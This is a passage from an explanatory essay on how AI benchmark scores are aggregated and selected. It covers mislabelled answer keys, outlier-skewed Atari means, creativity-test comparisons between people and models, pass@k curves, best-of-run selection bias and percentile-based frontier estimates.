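Digital Applied also reports that the ranking of models stayed similar while all their scores rose. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but rankings may not always hold. According to a January 2026 entry in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading software had rejected correct answers that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 gave to one problem. These were among the strongest models then available, so the error hid part of their lead over weaker ones.

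Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this pattern into a way of finding mistakes. On a sound question, stronger models are more likely to match the key. On a question with a wrong key, they are less likely to match it, because they more often give the correct answer. Land and Bikel replace the simple sigmoid with

floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

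where *C* and *D* are again capability and difficulty. The floor is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. They fit each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flag the question if the second version explains the results better.

They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 combined the outputs of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. This check may miss mistakes that strong models share. The method can also confuse a faulty question with one that is too hard for every current model.

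One model that Land and Bikel tested, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the mislabelled keys, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that it may have been trained on related data or tuned too closely to these benchmarks. A frontier record could favour such a model because the record keeps only the highest score.

Some tasks, such as marking essays, have no indisputable answers. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) calculates the best score that an ideal system could reach when the human marks contain errors, and warns that agreement between two human markers can understate that ceiling. If two equally reliable markers' scores correlate at 0.64, classical test theory implies that each marker's scores correlate at 0.80, the square root of 0.64, with the essays' true quality. An ideal system could therefore agree with a marker better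 than another marker does, but its correlation with that marker's scores could not exceed 0.80.

The unavoidable part of the error can be large. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a benchmark for identifying emotions in text, comes from disagreement among the people who labelled it, so a better model could not remove that part.

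Mathematicians can do without an answer key by having a computer check the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They must write the proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. An error in translating a problem into Lean could still make that problem invalid, but nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. This score is close to the bottom of the scale, where solving one more problem would raise it by half.

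## What skewed scores do to averages and maxima

On a scale with no upper limit, one task can add more to the average than all the others together. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into this problem early because old Atari video games were one of their standard tests.

Each game awards points on its own scale, so researchers convert an agent's points into a human-normalised score:

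(agent − random play) / (average human − random play)

On a human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. If random play earns 10 points in a game, the human earns 20 and the agent earns 510, the agent's normalized score is 50. If the human had earned 60 points, the same agent would score only 10. A very high score can therefore mean either that the agent plays very well or that the human barely beat random play.

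*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. On a benchmark of 55 games, where human level is a score of 1, the agents DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 on James Bond. That game alone added more than 0.9 to each agent's mean, almost as much as human-level play on all 55 games would have.

### A hundred runs instead of three

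Training is partly random, so the same algorithm produces a better agent in one run than in another. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. In 2021, most studies using it trained each algorithm three or five times and compared the medians. Agarwal and colleagues trained five influential algorithms 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs to see how much a study's result depends on which runs it happens to get.

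Published medians were often well above or below the value the algorithm would reach on average. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Getting a reliable median took 50 to 100 runs, more than most research projects could do.

Some of the confusion came from teams that reported maxima. Many teams reported an agent's score at the end of training, but others, including the developers of the CURL algorithm, used procedures that took a maximum. This made CURL seem better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER's results rose far above those published for CURL.

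These were small game-playing agents from several years ago, and the randomness came from training them repeatedly. Testers of language models usually run one trained model many times instead, but they too have to combine results from very different tasks into one number.

### Five summaries of the same scores

A mean is the obvious way to combine the 26 scores. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with four alternatives.

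- The median is taken over the games' average scores.
- The interquartile mean pools every run on every game, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, normally 1. A score above the target counts as a shortfall of zero, and a smaller gap is better.
- A performance profile is a curve. For every threshold, it gives the share of runs that scored above it.

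Suppose an agent scores 50 on one of 26 games and 0.5 on the other 25. The table compares it with two possible successors, one that doubles the high score and one that reaches human level on the other 25 games.

| Scores on the 26 games | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50, 25 at 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| One at 100, 25 at 0.5 | 4.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
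| One at 50, 25 at 1 | 2.88 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the one exceptional score adds four times as much to the mean as doubling all the others, but a top-tail score may not reflect it at all. The 90th percentile of the original agent's scores is 0.5, because the exceptional game is only one of 26, less than 4% of the set.

The median isn't affected by the outlier, but it ignores too many of the other scores. An agent that scores 0 on 12 games and 0.5 on the other 14 has a median of 0.5 but an interquartile mean of 0.29. The interquartile mean also needs fewer runs because it averages the middle half of all the results. With medians, it took 25 runs to establish that one algorithm was 25% better than another, and 100 runs when the difference was 10%.

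The original agent's performance profile is 100% up to a threshold of 0.5, then drops to 3.8% (one game in 26) and stays there until 50, so the full curve shows both the typical game and the exception. The area under the curve is the mean, 0.5 + 49.5/26 = 2.40. The optimality gap of 0.48 is the area between the curve and the 100% line from a threshold of 0 to 1.

Profiles of real agents often cross. On the 55-game benchmark, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any score threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. A summary that depends on high scores would therefore favour IQN, and one that depends on low scores would favour Rainbow. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of several algorithms changed with the summary used, so they recommend publishing the profile and several summaries, all with confidence intervals.

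### What trimming discards

The interquartile mean is useful if the extreme results are accidents. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that on a single task, extreme results may be the most important thing about an algorithm. They tested DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari, on small standard problems and found rare catastrophic failures in nearly all of them. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space instead of landing. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every attempt.

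On a problem called PuddleWorld, about 5% of the runs did very badly. The chance of seeing none of these failures is 60% with ten runs and 77% with five. Even when a study includes a failure, trimming can remove it from the average. A set of 20 runs would have one failure on average, and the interquartile mean drops the worst five runs. Someone who trains a single agent has a one in 20 chance of getting a bad one, but the interquartile mean would be almost the same if that chance were zero.

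Patterson and colleagues do accept trimming across a large collection of games. Pong is nearly trivial for these agents and Montezuma's Revenge is nearly impossible, so neither game helps much in comparing the agents.

Lim, Sha and colleagues object to trimming scores in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They examined six agents on Atari 100k, mostly with five runs each, and found that the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of scores, removed whole games instead of unlucky runs. Almost every run of Boxing, Krull and Crazy Climber fell in the top quarter, and almost every run of Private Eye and Seaquest fell in the bottom quarter. An agent could improve on its worst games without raising its interquartile mean, so developers who compete on interquartile mean have little reason to work on those games.

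The mean has hidden the same weakness. Lim and colleagues divided the 26 games into 13 on which four earlier agents had averaged about 75% of the human level or more, and 13 on which they had done worse. An agent called DIAMOND had the highest mean on the full benchmark, 1.46, but the lowest score of all the agents they compared on the second group. Its mean on the first group was 21 times its mean on the second, which implies means of about 2.8 and 0.13.

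A "superhuman" mean is also less impressive than it sounds, since earlier agents with means of around 1.0 beat the human score on only 8 to 11 of the 26 games. Agents tend to get their highest normalised scores on games where people score low, because the divisor in the formula is then small.

### Caps and harmonic means

The optimality gap limits the effect of outliers by capping every score at a target. Agarwal and colleagues defend this where gains above the target matter little, for example when the aim is to reach human level. Lim and colleagues criticise the measure for ignoring all progress above the target. If the target is 1, an agent that scores 1 on every game and one that scores 100 on every game both have a gap of zero.

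Raising the cap doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of cap still determines how much the exceptional game counts. In the 26-game example, the mean is 0.52 with a cap of 1, 0.87 with a cap of 10 and 2.40 with a cap of 50. Nothing in the scores justifies choosing one cap over another.

Caps can hide very bad results as well as very good ones. In Mountain Car, an agent has to get a car up a hill in as few steps as possible, and one that gets stuck may take thousands. Some versions of the test stop each attempt after 200 steps. Suppose nine attempts take 150 steps each and the tenth takes 10,000. The average is 1,135 steps without the limit and 155 with it. Patterson and colleagues tested an algorithm called EQRC with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the short limits made it look better and much more consistent.

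Lim and colleagues propose combining the two halves of the benchmark with a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the means on the favourable and unfavourable games. For DIAMOND this gives about 0.25. The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is always less than twice the smaller one, so an agent cannot make up for a weak half with one very high score. With its score of 50 in one half, the agent in the 26-game example has a harmonic mean of 0.90, and no improvement on that game alone could raise it to 1.

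The harmonic mean had the opposite effect on the TabArena leaderboard, where using it to average ranks favoured models that are best on a few datasets. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest numbers, which are a model's best results when averaging ranks but its worst when averaging scores.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. The split into halves depends on which four agents Lim and colleagues used to make it. The score for each half is still an ordinary mean, so one game can dominate it. They could not take the harmonic mean over all 26 games because some scores are zero or negative. They also designed JEDI, the agent that leads on the new measure but has an ordinary mean of 1.36, below DIAMOND's. On the unfavourable half, JEDI came first by mean but second by interquartile mean, which suggests that a few games account for part of its lead.

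### The average model and the best people

Averages and top-tail scores can rank two groups differently even without extreme outliers, if one group's scores are more spread out. Recent comparisons of people and language models on a creativity test are an example.

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between pairs of those words, which a program calculates from statistics on how words occur together. Most scores lie between 50 and 100. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries with the scores of 500 answers from each model.

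GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same. Several other models released between January 2023 and June 2025 also beat the average person. But the top half, top quarter and top tenth of people each had a higher mean score than any model's mean.

But the second comparison is lopsided. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues averaged only the highest-scoring people, while they averaged all 500 answers from each model. By the same procedure, the top half of GPT-4's answers would outscore GPT-4's overall average. Matching the average of the top half of people is also harder than scoring in the top half. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58 for a separate sample of 26,585 people. If those scores followed a normal curve, the top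 half would average about 86 and the top tenth about 92. A model would have to outscore roughly 79% of people to match the average of the top half, and 96% to match that of the top tenth. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the people in the larger study.

A better comparison includes the spread of scores on both sides. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) describes a study by University of Hong Kong researchers, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with 10,000 people and 200,000 answers from AI systems. Both groups averaged about 79. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the AI systems' ranged only from 70 to 85, so on these figures the best people beat the best AI answers. The AI range was narrower despite 20 times as many answers, although more data usually widens a range.

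A difference in spread alone can make high scores much rarer. Suppose people's scores and a model's scores both follow normal curves with an average of 79, but the standard deviation is 6.6 for people and 3 for the model. About one person in 21 would score above 90, compared with one model answer in 8,000. The model's average would have to rise to 85 for it to score above 90 as often as people do. The model would also score very low far less often, so a user who needs one acceptable answer might still prefer it.

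Neither the average nor the best score measures variety across many answers. GPT-4 Turbo used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. In the Hong Kong study, 1,000 words drawn at random included 577 different words when they came from people and 181 when they came from AI systems. A company that asks a model for a thousand ideas may therefore get much less variety than it would from a thousand people, even if each answer is as good.

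The human lead depends on the set-up, which is a reason not to read too much into it. Chen and Ding's *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people when it always chose its most likely next word. By the rough calculation above, that would put it level with the average of the top tenth of people. The paper used a different comparison group, so the two results may not be directly comparable, but the same model's rank evidently varies a lot between studies.

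The test may also measure something narrower than creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that in people it mainly captures novelty, and compares language models with two programs that involve no creativity, one that picks random words and one built to exploit the scoring. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked that models scored higher when asked for different words than when asked for any ten words. This shows that the models followed the instructions, but not that a high score requires creativity. Lists of ten words are also far too little evidence for their conclusion that AI is unlikely to replace people in the most demanding creative jobs.

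Averages may also be a poor measure of progress at the top. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each on 700 answers. Average scores rose with size but flattened among the largest models. If larger models mainly produced more varied answers, their best answers could keep improving while the average hardly moved.

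### Checking whether an extreme result repeats

An extreme result is noise if it disappears when testers repeat the measurement. They can check this by splitting the runs in two, picking out the best or worst results in one half, and seeing whether they are also extreme in the other. Results that came from luck will usually be closer to the average in the second half. The extreme Atari scores pass a similar test, because agents scored very high or very low on the same games in nearly every run. Trimming those games therefore discards real information about the agents.

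DQN's failed runs are harder to classify. Nobody can tell in advance which run will fail, but the failure rate is a stable property of the algorithm, and a tester can measure it with enough runs. If the rate is 5%, a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reporting the failure rate with the mean or interquartile mean would be more useful than reporting either number alone.

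On James Bond, two agents built in different ways both scored above 50, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the scores may reflect a weak human reference as much as the agents' skill. Repeating the runs would not settle this, but comparing the agents' raw points with those of a stronger human player would.

Part of the best people's lead on the word test is probably luck, since anyone can happen to produce one unusually good list. Suppose people's scores on two lists had a correlation of 0.7. The top tenth on the first list, who averaged about 92 in the calculation above, would then average about 89 on the second, still above GPT-4's 85.6. If the correlation were only 0.4, they would average about 85.5 and the lead would be gone.

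## How much of a maximum comes from extra attempts and selection

A system's best score tends to rise with more runs even if its ability never changes, because luck affects each score and the maximum is the luckiest result. If the scores of repeated runs follow a normal curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54, the best of 100 is 2.51 and the best of 1,000 is 3.24.

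### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how much GPT-5 gains from repeated attempts. It ran the model 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems and counted how many the model solved at least once. It also graded 16 runs that OpenAI had made with ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent could search the web, but GPT-5 could not in this test.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5, pass@k | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent, pass@k | Gain from doubling (points) |
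|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

GPT-5 solved 85 problems with one attempt per problem and 134 with 32 attempts. Each doubling of the attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, the next 32 attempts would add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's pass@k would level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent's gains shrank at a similar rate from a higher starting point, so it would gain about six more points.

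A bug made the tests run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high. In Epoch AI's standard set-up, GPT-5 scored 27% at high effort and 25% at medium, so the ceiling at high effort could be a few points higher.

GPT-5 scores higher than ChatGPT Agent with one or two attempts per problem, but ChatGPT Agent scores higher with four or more. Training can also raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines this effect in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check. The model can become more reliable on some problems but stop solving others at all, so the paper reports scores for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts.

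Extra attempts raise the best run's score much less than they raise pass@k. A second attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of solving a problem, which is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. GPT-5 gained 5.4 points from the second attempt, so the average variance per problem is 0.054, and the score of a 290-problem run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of 32 runs should be about 2.07 standard deviations, or 2.8 points, above the mean. GPT-5's best run would then score around 32%, while its pass@32 is 46%.

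To check whether many more attempts would help, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems drawn at random from those no model had solved. It solved none of them. Counting earlier attempts, it failed 132 times in a row on each problem, which rules out a success probability above about 2.2% per attempt with 95% confidence. The test is weaker evidence about the rest of the benchmark. Models had together solved 57% of the problems, which left 125 unsolved. If GPT-5 could have solved a fifth of those within 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would still have missed all of them about 10% of the time. Epoch AI claims only that GPT-5 would not solve many more problems with 100 more attempts at each.

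### Why some curves keep rising

Epoch AI ran the experiment partly because earlier evidence had suggested that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of *k*, so that each doubling of *k* adds the same number of points. At 5.4 points per doubling, GPT-5 would have reached 56% after 32 attempts and 100% after about 9,000.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found growth close to this pattern in weaker models. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, but only 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, because each attempt there is long and expensive. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved rose from 15.9% on one attempt to 56%, an average of five points per doubling. The best system at the time solved 43% on a single attempt. On competitive programming problems, a small Google model, Gemma-2B,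 went from 0.02% to 7.1%. Repetition didn't help the Pythia models, an older open family with little training on code, which solved none of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

A model with a fixed chance of solving a problem should solve it quickly or hardly ever, so steady growth over thousands of attempts is surprising at first. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the problem is still unsolved is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after fifty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each of 128 mathematics problems, but the average failure rate across the problems fell much more slowly.

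This happens because the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with a success probability well above 1/*k*, so those still unsolved are mainly the ones below 1/*k*. The curve at large *k* therefore depends on how many problems have tiny success probabilities. If the share of problems below a small probability *x* is proportional to *x*ᵇ, then the share still unsolved after *k* attempts is roughly proportional to 1/*k*ᵇ. With *b* = 0.2, halving the number of unsolved problems takes 32 times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a curve of this kind appears only if the success probabilities are distributed this way near zero.

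A curve levels off below 100% if some problems have a success probability of exactly zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that no sampling budget gets past the share of problems that the model never solves. GPT-5's results fit a combination of such problems and a power-law tail. If half of the 290 problems are out of reach, the number of other problems still unsolved is 60 after one attempt, then 44, 31, 22, 15 and 11 as the attempts double. It falls by about 30% each time, as a tail with *b* = 0.5 would predict. In that case, pass@256 would be about 49%.

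That calculation fits a simple formula to six points from the same 32 runs, so it is only a rough guide. Epoch AI also notes that it can't rule out a curve that keeps rising extremely slowly. Even a real ceiling might not reflect a limit on GPT-5's ability, because extra attempts don't help on a problem whose answer key is wrong. The 2026 review that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems came after this experiment.

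### Predicting a curve from a few attempts

From *n* attempts at a problem, testers can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to *n*. Brown and colleagues consider all groups of *k* attempts, as Yao and colleagues do for pass^k, but count the groups with at least one success. If a model succeeded twice in ten attempts, 196 of the 252 groups of five contain a success, so the estimate for pass@5 is 0.78. Using the observed 20% success rate as *p* in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

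When *k* is larger than *n*, testers have to extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show why this often fails in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different trend from the later part.

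For example, suppose the share of unsolved problems after *k* attempts is 0.6/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. It falls from 70% after one attempt to 14% after ten, a fivefold drop. After 1,000 attempts it is still 5%, because by then the slowly falling second term makes up almost all of the total. If the share had kept falling fivefold with each tenfold increase in attempts, it would be only about 0.6%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead use a beta distribution to estimate how success probabilities vary across problems, and calculate pass@k from that. They also concentrate the attempts on the hardest problems, since these determine the curve at large *k*. In their tests, this method predicted the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. But it assumes that every problem has some chance of success. If a benchmark had wrong answer keys or problems the model couldn't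 solve, the method would still predict an eventual score of 100%, even if it fitted the first few attempts well.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing can distort all of these curves. Suppose that, on a test with four options per question, one system knows half the answers and guesses the rest, while another guesses every answer. They score 63% and 25% on one attempt but 97% and 94% on pass@10, so the extra attempts remove almost all of the difference between them.

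With enough attempts, guessing can also raise the maximum on questions without answer options. On the two sets of mathematics word problems that Brown and colleagues used, an attempt counted as a success if the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 10,000 random guesses will almost certainly include it. On one of these sets, the success rate of a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Lucky guesses may explain some of that increase. Guessing can explain much less of the growth on tasks where a model has to write a working program or a proof that software checks.

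### The best model for each question

Choosing between models inflates a maximum in the same way as choosing between attempts. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, giving each model ten attempts at each question. They wanted to know how well a user would do by sending every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Taking the highest of the 21 success rates on each question and averaging these over the benchmark overestimates this, because some models have a high success rate on a question only through luck in those ten attempts.

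The size of this error is easiest to see when the models are equally good. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result and *G* the number of attempts per model. Each model's observed average then has a standard deviation of σ/√*G*. The chance that a normally distributed value is more than *t* standard deviations above its mean is very roughly e^(−*t*²/2), so among *L* models about *L* × e^(−*t*²/2) exceed that level. This number equals one when *t* = √(2 ln *L*), which is therefore about where the highest average will be. The error is approximately

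σ × √(2 ln *L* / *G*)

For 21 models that each have a 50% chance on every question, σ is 0.5, and with ten attempts the approximation gives an error of 0.5 × √(6.09/10), or 0.39. This is too high for so few models, because the highest of 21 normal values is on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, not 2.47. Using 1.89 reduces the error to 0.30, and a direct calculation for pass-or-fail results gives 0.29. Picking the model with the best results on each question would therefore appear to score about 80%, although every model's true success rate is 50%. Four times as many attempts would halve the error to about 0.15.

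In the real data the error was much smaller. Averaged over the 16 benchmarks, the best single model scored 82.4%, while the estimate for choosing among models was 89.4% before correction and 88.8% after. Most models almost always succeed or almost always fail on a given question, so there is little luck to select for. Fowler and colleagues say that the error inflates accuracy by up to 8.7%. This seems to be a relative figure, because the largest gap they list is 4.5 points, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. The best single model scored 35.8% there, and the estimate fell from 53.6% to 49.1% after correction, so about a quarter of the apparent gain over the best single model came from luck.

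The error was larger for cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the uncorrected estimate of the chosen models' cost was about a third below the corrected one, because the method also tends to select models that happened to be cheap in the ten attempts.

Fowler and colleagues correct the error by calculating the estimate for different numbers of attempts and extrapolating to an unlimited number. The extrapolation is uncertain because, in their simulations, the error followed a predictable pattern only from about 50 attempts per model. A simpler check is to use five of the ten attempts to choose the best model for each question and the other five to score it. With 21 equally good models, the score would correctly come out at about 50%. If the models differ, it would be slightly too low, because five attempts are sometimes too few to identify the best one. The true value should lie between this score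 and the uncorrected one.

The 82% of model performance that benchmarks miss, according to the paper's subtitle, is an average reduction in the error rate. It assumes a perfect, free judge that picks a correct answer whenever one exists among 210 attempts, ten from each model. Without such a judge, choosing the best model for each question reduces errors by 54% on average. Achieving the 82% reduction cost $9.34 on average, compared with $0.17 for the best single model.

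Averaging the reductions over benchmarks also gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with few errors left. The overall average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2% with the best model for each question (a 36% reduction) and to 4.8% with the perfect judge (73%). On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the judge reached 100% with a single answer from each model. If all 21 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 99.8% of the time.

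All eleven people who wrote the paper list an affiliation with Martian, which develops software for routing questions to different models and so benefits if the gains from routing look large. The correction for luck works against that interest, and the paper states its assumptions about the judge, but its subtitle and abstract lead with the most favourable number.

### The best version or the best run

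A developer can make the same kind of selection by testing several unreleased versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the developer runs each once on 290 problems, with the same run-to-run variation as GPT-5 on FrontierMath. The best score would be about 2.1 points too high on average. Outsiders couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know the developer had tested ten versions.

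Usually some versions really are better than others. If these differences are as large as the variation due to luck, the winner would score about three points above the average version, and half of that lead would be real. The developer can test the winning version again to find out how much of the lead is real, and publish only the new result. Luck adds more to the winner's score on small benchmarks.

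*ExplorationBench* ranks systems by their best run, but it compares best runs only when the systems have had the same number of runs. It also publishes the mean and every individual result, so readers can judge the effect of selection. Choosing the best of three runs raised scores much more in one of the benchmark's two parts than in the other. In the part with the altered programming language, the ten systems' best runs averaged about 65% and their means about 46%. In the part where systems write formal proofs under altered rules of logic, the best runs averaged 74% and the means 68%.

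Most of the variation in this test came from what a system had learned during the run. At the end of each run, the system answered every question three times with no further chance to experiment. The standard deviation of these repeated scores was at most 4.7 points, while complete runs by the same system ended up to 73 points apart. Repeating only the final answers would therefore have missed most of the variation.

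The researchers also gave each system the experiments from its best run in the programming part and let it work through the results again. Nine of the ten systems scored lower than before. Tencent's Hy4 preview, whose best run had reached 63.3%, scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7% in three repeat attempts. Some of the drop comes from the systems no longer being able to choose their own experiments. But the lower scores also suggest that a best run is hard to repeat even with the same evidence.

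### A high percentile instead of the maximum

Comparing the best of thousands of models raises the same difficulty, because some kinds of model have many more entries than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected benchmark scores for more than 7,000 models to estimate how well a model can do after a given amount of training computation. At each level of computation, they estimate the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models don't exceed, instead of using the highest score.

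The maximum depends on how many models people trained, how widely they searched for good settings and how many weak versions they discarded. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected maximum is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten models and 3.24 for 1,000, while the 98th percentile stays at 2.05. A line through the maxima could therefore rise only because more people were training models of a certain size.

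A single odd result can also determine a maximum. One model in the collection, built on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on a hard mathematics test. The next best model with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The first model's name includes "Benchmaxx", but Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish why it did so well. They argue that a real improvement in training usually spreads to several models, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions or training aimed at one benchmark.

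With only ten models at a given level of computation, there is an 82% chance that none exceeds the true 98th percentile, so the percentile can't be read directly from the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit one smooth curve to all levels at once. Their fitting rule adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point by which a model's score is above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it is below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty from each model above it and increases the penalty from each model below it, and these changes balance when 2% of the models are above the curve.

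This kind of curve makes a prediction that can be tested on later models, which a line through the maxima doesn't. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the models of one period and counted how many models of the next period scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 2%, but a share of zero would also be within that range. On the hard mathematics test, more of the newer models exceeded the curve than expected, which is a sign of real progress at the top. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile on that test rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end.

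A percentile can still mislead if developers publish only their best models, because every published score has then already been selected. It also reacts slowly to a breakthrough by a single developer, because one exceptional model among hundreds barely moves the 98th percentile until others copy the method. The percentile is therefore a good measure of what a competent developer can expect to achieve, but a poor substitute for the frontier record for measuring what the strongest existing model can do.

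### More attempts and more money

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős in an official run that allowed one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts by the same version, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Over all attempts, the model solved five problems.

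| Problem | Successes | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 problems | 0 of 172 | |

The best-case result is two and a half times the official score, but repetition alone probably explains little of the difference. The model solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, for less than $300 each time. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official limit. More attempts at the original budget might therefore have added nothing, although they could have produced a cheaper solution to one of the three.

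The extra solutions also cost more each. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost roughly $200,000, or about $67,000 each. Most of that money went to failed attempts.

Epoch AI states that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, because the budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied. It reports them anyway, since a solution to an open problem is worth having however many attempts it took. The 3% is how often GPT-6 Astra solves such a problem for $300, while the five solutions show that it can solve at least 7% of them with more money and more attempts.

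Together, the 172 failures on the other 63 problems make an average success rate above about 1.7% per attempt unlikely. They show much less about any single problem, because most had only two to five attempts. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

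## Whether today's best case predicts tomorrow's average

The early-warning argument for best-case measures assumes that later AI systems will soon do routinely what one system has done once. FrontierMath is a good test of this because Epoch AI tracks how many of its problems at least one model has solved.

### A forecast from October 2025

By October 2025, models had collectively solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, while the best single run had solved 29%. Epoch AI argued that if a model finds the right ideas for a problem even once, later models are more likely to solve it reliably.

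Epoch AI also estimated how far the pooled solve rate could rise without any new models. More runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add seven points, and more runs of all the other models another six, for a limit of about 70%. The six-point figure was a guess, because Epoch AI assumed that the other models had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent.

The models solved many of the same problems, which made it plausible that a single successor could match their combined results. Epoch AI had sorted its 127 runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems had a solution in at least two groups. If each model had solved a different part of the benchmark, a successor would have needed all their separate strengths.

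An earlier Epoch AI report projected a single-run score of about 70% for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI later found this believable, since models had already solved almost that share of the problems at least once. It suggested checking which problems the gains came from when a model reached that level. Gains on problems that some model had already solved would mean better reliability, while gains on the others would mean a real advance in ability.

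### What happened on Tiers 1 to 3

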